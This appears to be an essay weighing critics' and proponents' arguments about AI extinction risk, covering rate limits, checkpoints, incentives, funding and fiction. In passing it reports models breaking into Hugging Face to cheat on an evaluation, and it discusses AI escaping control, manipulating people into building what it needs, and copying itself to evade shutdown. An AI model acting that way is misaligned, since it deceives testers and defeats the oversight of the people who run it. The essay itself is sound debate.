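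Part of the forecast is that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from it. Developers must wait for the data, and the public may not agree to be test subjects. If dangerous abilities need the same slow practice, people should have advance warning of them.

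In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor did not rely on slow adoption when they discussed misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Automated tools had for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and they became mainly defensive even though anyone could download them. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can intervene at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that such transitions had been painful before, and that hospitals, schools and power grids were at real risk.

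That essay is about people who misuse AI, but its reasoning also applies to systems that act against their operators' wishes. An escaped system would not have to wait for companies to reorganise their workflows either, so slow adoption gives no more protection against it than against a human attacker.

A day later, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan joined three colleagues in criticising Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. But the five accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Such an agent is harder to think of as a tool, though it may still do exactly what its operators want. Both pieces appeared before the break-in at Hugging Face.

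*AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal on LessWrong, grants that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that events have falsified, or soon will, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Such mistakes would weaken their case, which depends partly on limits to AI's abilities, but wouldn't show that people will lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that could fail. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also warned that readers whom GPT-5's disappointing release had nudged towards their view might have misunderstood that view, which is some evidence that they aren't merely protecting a conclusion.

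### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attacked the analogy with extinct species that Krueger had used that spring. They argued that superior intelligence does not decide which species survive. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died were likely more intelligent than plants. One species destroys another by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and on their account AI could do none of these by itself. People supply its chips and electricity, and a superintelligent system would presumably know this and want to keep its suppliers alive. Before it could do without them, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people could notice the danger and intervene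 at each step.

The example of the plants is less reassuring than it seems, because it shows that a mass extinction can happen without intelligence or intent. A system that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. The checkpoints are a stronger argument, if people recognise them and agree to stop. Richards and colleagues accepted that a superintelligent system might manipulate people into building what it needs, and proposed countering this with the kind of training and software that people already use against online fraud.

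They also compared worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite and so outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. The case for taking AI risk seriously does not need an infinite loss. Among about 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 5 per cent chance to 400 million. Anyone who wants to give the risk low priority therefore has to show that its probability is tiny. Richards and colleagues inferred that most AI researchers privately consider the risk remote, since they keep working in the field. That inference is unsafe, because Hubinger has kept working at Anthropic despite his own high estimate.

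Two of the four teach at the University of Montreal, where Bengio works, and they published after he had announced his change of mind. They had plainly met the arguments, which a respected insider was making. They opposed making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, because governments and academics have limited money and attention, but they did not want research on the risk to stop.

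Other critics reject different steps in the argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares the supposed chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment with the record of 2023 to 2025. That record can refute a claim that the chain is already complete, but people who expect catastrophe only after superintelligence arrives would also have predicted no catastrophe in those years. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build superintelligence.

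The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects superintelligence eventually, but he objects that nobody has convincingly explained how such a machine, given a motive, would kill every last person. This is a serious gap in the case for extinction, but a smaller one in the case for permanent loss of control, which people could survive. Long timelines can't explain the view of Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford. He has argued that something like human-level AI may already exist, yet he puts extinction by AI on a par with an alien landing.

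### A wrong conclusion or a bad inference

The researchers who dismissed AI catastrophe could have reasoned well even if the risk is real, just as a doctor who examines a patient with a mild headache, finds nothing and sends him home may have reasoned well even if he turns out to have a rare tumour. They could also have been right but unreasonable, like a doctor who refuses to examine a healthy patient because headaches bore her. Carlini thought this was true of his own judgment that GPT-2 was harmless.

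In 2014, when the best systems could do little more than sort pictures, it was defensible to expect human-level AI to take many decades. But to justify leaving the danger unstudied, researchers also needed Ng's other premise, that early work would not help. The online law journal Jotwell published a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that states a strong version of this premise, that whatever people do now to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to have been mistargeted.

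Experience gives this premise some support. Grba notes that Russell's *Human Compatible* relies mainly on extrapolating from programs that optimise fixed objectives chosen by people. The most capable systems since then developed from programs that learned to predict text, so someone who prepared only for Russell's kind of machine would have missed a good deal. But a failure close to the one Russell described arose in the newer systems too, when models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, pursuing a result at the expense of what their testers wanted.

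The premise also justifies less than it seems to, because the reviewer was describing an argument against aggressive safety laws, such as the one California's governor vetoed in 2024. A mistaken research project would waste a few people's time rather than bind a whole industry, as a mistaken law would. One per cent of the conference authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2016 would have been about 16 people.

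*Radical Optionality* argues, by contrast, that governments can't wait until transformative AI exists, because they need years to build the capacity to govern it. It assumes there is a real possibility of such AI within ten years, which many researchers would have rejected in 2014. But their own forecasts gave little assurance of a long delay. An even chance of human-level machines by 2061 meant the machines could well arrive earlier, and nobody knew how long it would take to learn to control them.

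An individual researcher could reasonably leave the subject to others, as people do with most subjects. But someone has to take it up, and that is less likely in a field that ridicules it. Leaving it to others is therefore a sound defence for the researchers who told the 2016 survey that the problem was real but other work was more valuable. It does not excuse calling the subject fearmongering, and neither do Richards and colleagues, who thought the danger very unlikely but still supported some research on it.

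### Incentives to warn

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng asked why people who know a lot about AI take extreme positions about extinction. He wrote that companies that train large models have pushed for rules that would burden their competitors, including developers who release their models openly, and that entrepreneurs can impress investors with a product supposedly powerful enough to destroy the world. He added that warnings attract attention, let companies and politicians pose as saviours, and create business for firms that help others comply with regulation. Ng had also seen people begin with mild statements, receive praise and become more alarmist. He thought some kept going because they felt obliged to be consistent.

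Ng's letter has the same weakness as Krueger's diagnosis of the dismissers, since Ng had already decided the danger was unrealistic when he set out to explain why people believed in it. Some of his claims can be checked independently. He cites a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, and anyone could compare a campaigner's dated statements to see whether they grew more extreme as the campaigner got more attention. Ng discloses his strong support for open-source AI. He admits that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and writes that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

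Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a historical version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, use a different tactic, drawing attention away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes and towards future dangers. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

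Readers can accept this sequence of events whether or not they believe in the risk, but it does not show that there was a strategy. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the message worked. He also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. If companies normally do this, a company that plays up the harm it might do either is using a very unusual tactic or partly means what it says.

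Other critics focus on who benefits. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption hides data centres and AI weapons from view while executives grow rich. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses tech "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as humanity's only protection from it. Marcus, by contrast, accepts that many company staff are sincere. He complains that a decade of warnings has made the companies richer, because investors put in billions more when they hear that the technology is powerful enough to kill everyone. If he is right, the warnings have benefited the industry, but this benefit does not explain why people believe them.

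Companies fund the opposite message too. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political committees to fight state-level AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call for a slowdown that September, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia argued for running "as fast as you can". Nvidia profits when developers buy more chips, while a leading developer may profit from rules that hold back its rivals. But an employer's interests don't reliably predict what its staff will say. Meta's own AI chief warned of losing control in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

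### Funding and self-selection in the safety field

Philanthropic money raises a similar problem. Grba writes that existential risk studies, the academic study of threats to humanity's survival, attracted funding from the technology sector during the first two decades of this century. He complains that its scholars prefer to contemplate AI over calamities for which there is far more data. Marcus, who is hostile to the people who warn of doom, puts their total funding at close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. Donors who already took the risk seriously also paid for several of the surveys that measured researchers' concern.

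A donor convinced of the danger has a preferred answer, just as a drug company does. Forensic experts leaned towards whichever side had supposedly hired them, which is a reason to suspect funded researchers who warn of the danger as well as those who dismiss it. But a record of payments doesn't show that anyone's conclusions changed, here or in the case of the computer science professors who took money from large technology companies.

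Self-selection can produce agreement even without a financial incentive. Suppose that 1,000 researchers consider the risk, 50 find it alarming, and those 50 go to work on AI safety. An outsider who consults these specialists will find them unanimous, although 95 per cent of the researchers who considered the risk were not alarmed. The same sorting affects those who build AI. If the 50 would otherwise have worked on making models more capable, their departure leaves that work entirely to people who were not alarmed.

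### Fiction and the appeal of apocalypse

Each side has used fiction to explain the other's view. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan calls extinction by AI a made-up risk that exists mainly because of films and the entertainment industry. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the AI industry of exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and then believing its own myth. Grba adds that science fiction has inspired generations of engineers and can make a concept seem established whether or not it is valid. On the other side, Carlini and Krueger think fiction led researchers to reject the danger.

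Films could frighten some people and embarrass others, but then a film can't explain anyone's opinion unless we also know why it affected that person one way rather than the other. The experiments outside machine learning fit Kaplan's version slightly better, because when films changed people's concern or opposition, they tended to increase it. Kaplan's version is also limited, since Russell's argument about badly specified objectives doesn't use a film plot. Mounk also suggested that AI systems might learn from the fiction in their training data how a machine is supposed to take over, in which case the stories could contribute to a real danger.

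The absurdity heuristic also has a counterpart, in that some people find an idea compelling because it is dramatic. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay, places fear of AI in a series of recent American alarms that includes climate change and Covid. In each case people imagine a sudden loss of control, extrapolate a rising trend and treat the result as humanity's possible fate. The essay concedes that some of these alarms will prove more far-sighted than others, and Covid did kill millions of people. The appeal of apocalyptic ideas may explain why such warnings spread, but it doesn't show which of them are true.

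### How far the replies reach

The worry did not begin as marketing by today's AI companies. Wiener and Good published their warnings in the 1960s, and *Is This the Singularity?* notes that Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 of the possible "physical extinction of the human race". None of them could have been protecting an AI company's share price. This history is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's argument, which is about why politicians took up an old idea in 2023. Nor does it rule out the explanation that the worry came from fiction, since Vinge was also a novelist.

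Some people who gave warnings also met with hostility or made sacrifices. An AAAI fellow compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Krueger's companions looked at him as if he were crazy. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market listing, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. In *AI #189*, Zvi, a committed advocate of caution, describes personal attacks on people linked to AI safety and the firing of three OpenAI safety employees, though the firings are relevant only if the employees were fired for speaking out. Such hostility and sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but Marcus already grants that the staff are sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Giving warnings also brought rewards, and Marcus calls Coxon a "media darling".

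### What follows if both sides are biased

The earlier invented example of experts who dismiss dangers can be extended to a second group, which warns of them. Without bias, this group warns of 90 per cent of the 100 real dangers and 30 per cent of the 900 false alarms. With a bias as strong as the one assumed for the first group, it warns of 80 per cent of the false alarms. The table shows the number of situations in which one group dismisses and the other warns, assuming that they judge independently.

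| Whose bias the reader allows for | Real dangers | False alarms | Probability of real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group's | 27 | 243 | 10% |
| Only that of those who dismiss | 72 | 243 | 23% |
| Only that of those who warn | 27 | 648 | 4% |
| Both groups' | 72 | 648 | 10% |

A reader who applies error theories only to her opponents can more than double her estimate or cut it by more than half. If she applies them to both groups, her estimate stays at its initial 10 per cent. The first row also gives 10 per cent, but there two informative verdicts cancel out, whereas in the last row neither verdict is very informative.

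However, the idea that both sides are equally biased is an assumption. Pairing each explanation for dismissing the risk with a similar one for worrying about it does not show that the two are equally strong. Their relative strength has also changed over time. Few people could make a living by warning about AI in 1972, when Michie was asking for £4,000 to study the subject, so money explains little of the concern from that period. By 2026, large sums were available on both sides.

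The arguments matter more when the testimony counts for less. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that executives may want a slowdown for selfish reasons but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. We can't tell from executives' motives whether the checkpoints would come early enough, or whether a system could keep itself running without human suppliers. A test of whether a model can copy itself and evade shutdown would be more useful, but only if people with no stake in the answer can repeat it. Kapoor and Narayanan raised the same problem of repeatability about Google's operating system, because the company had not released the prompt, code or logs.
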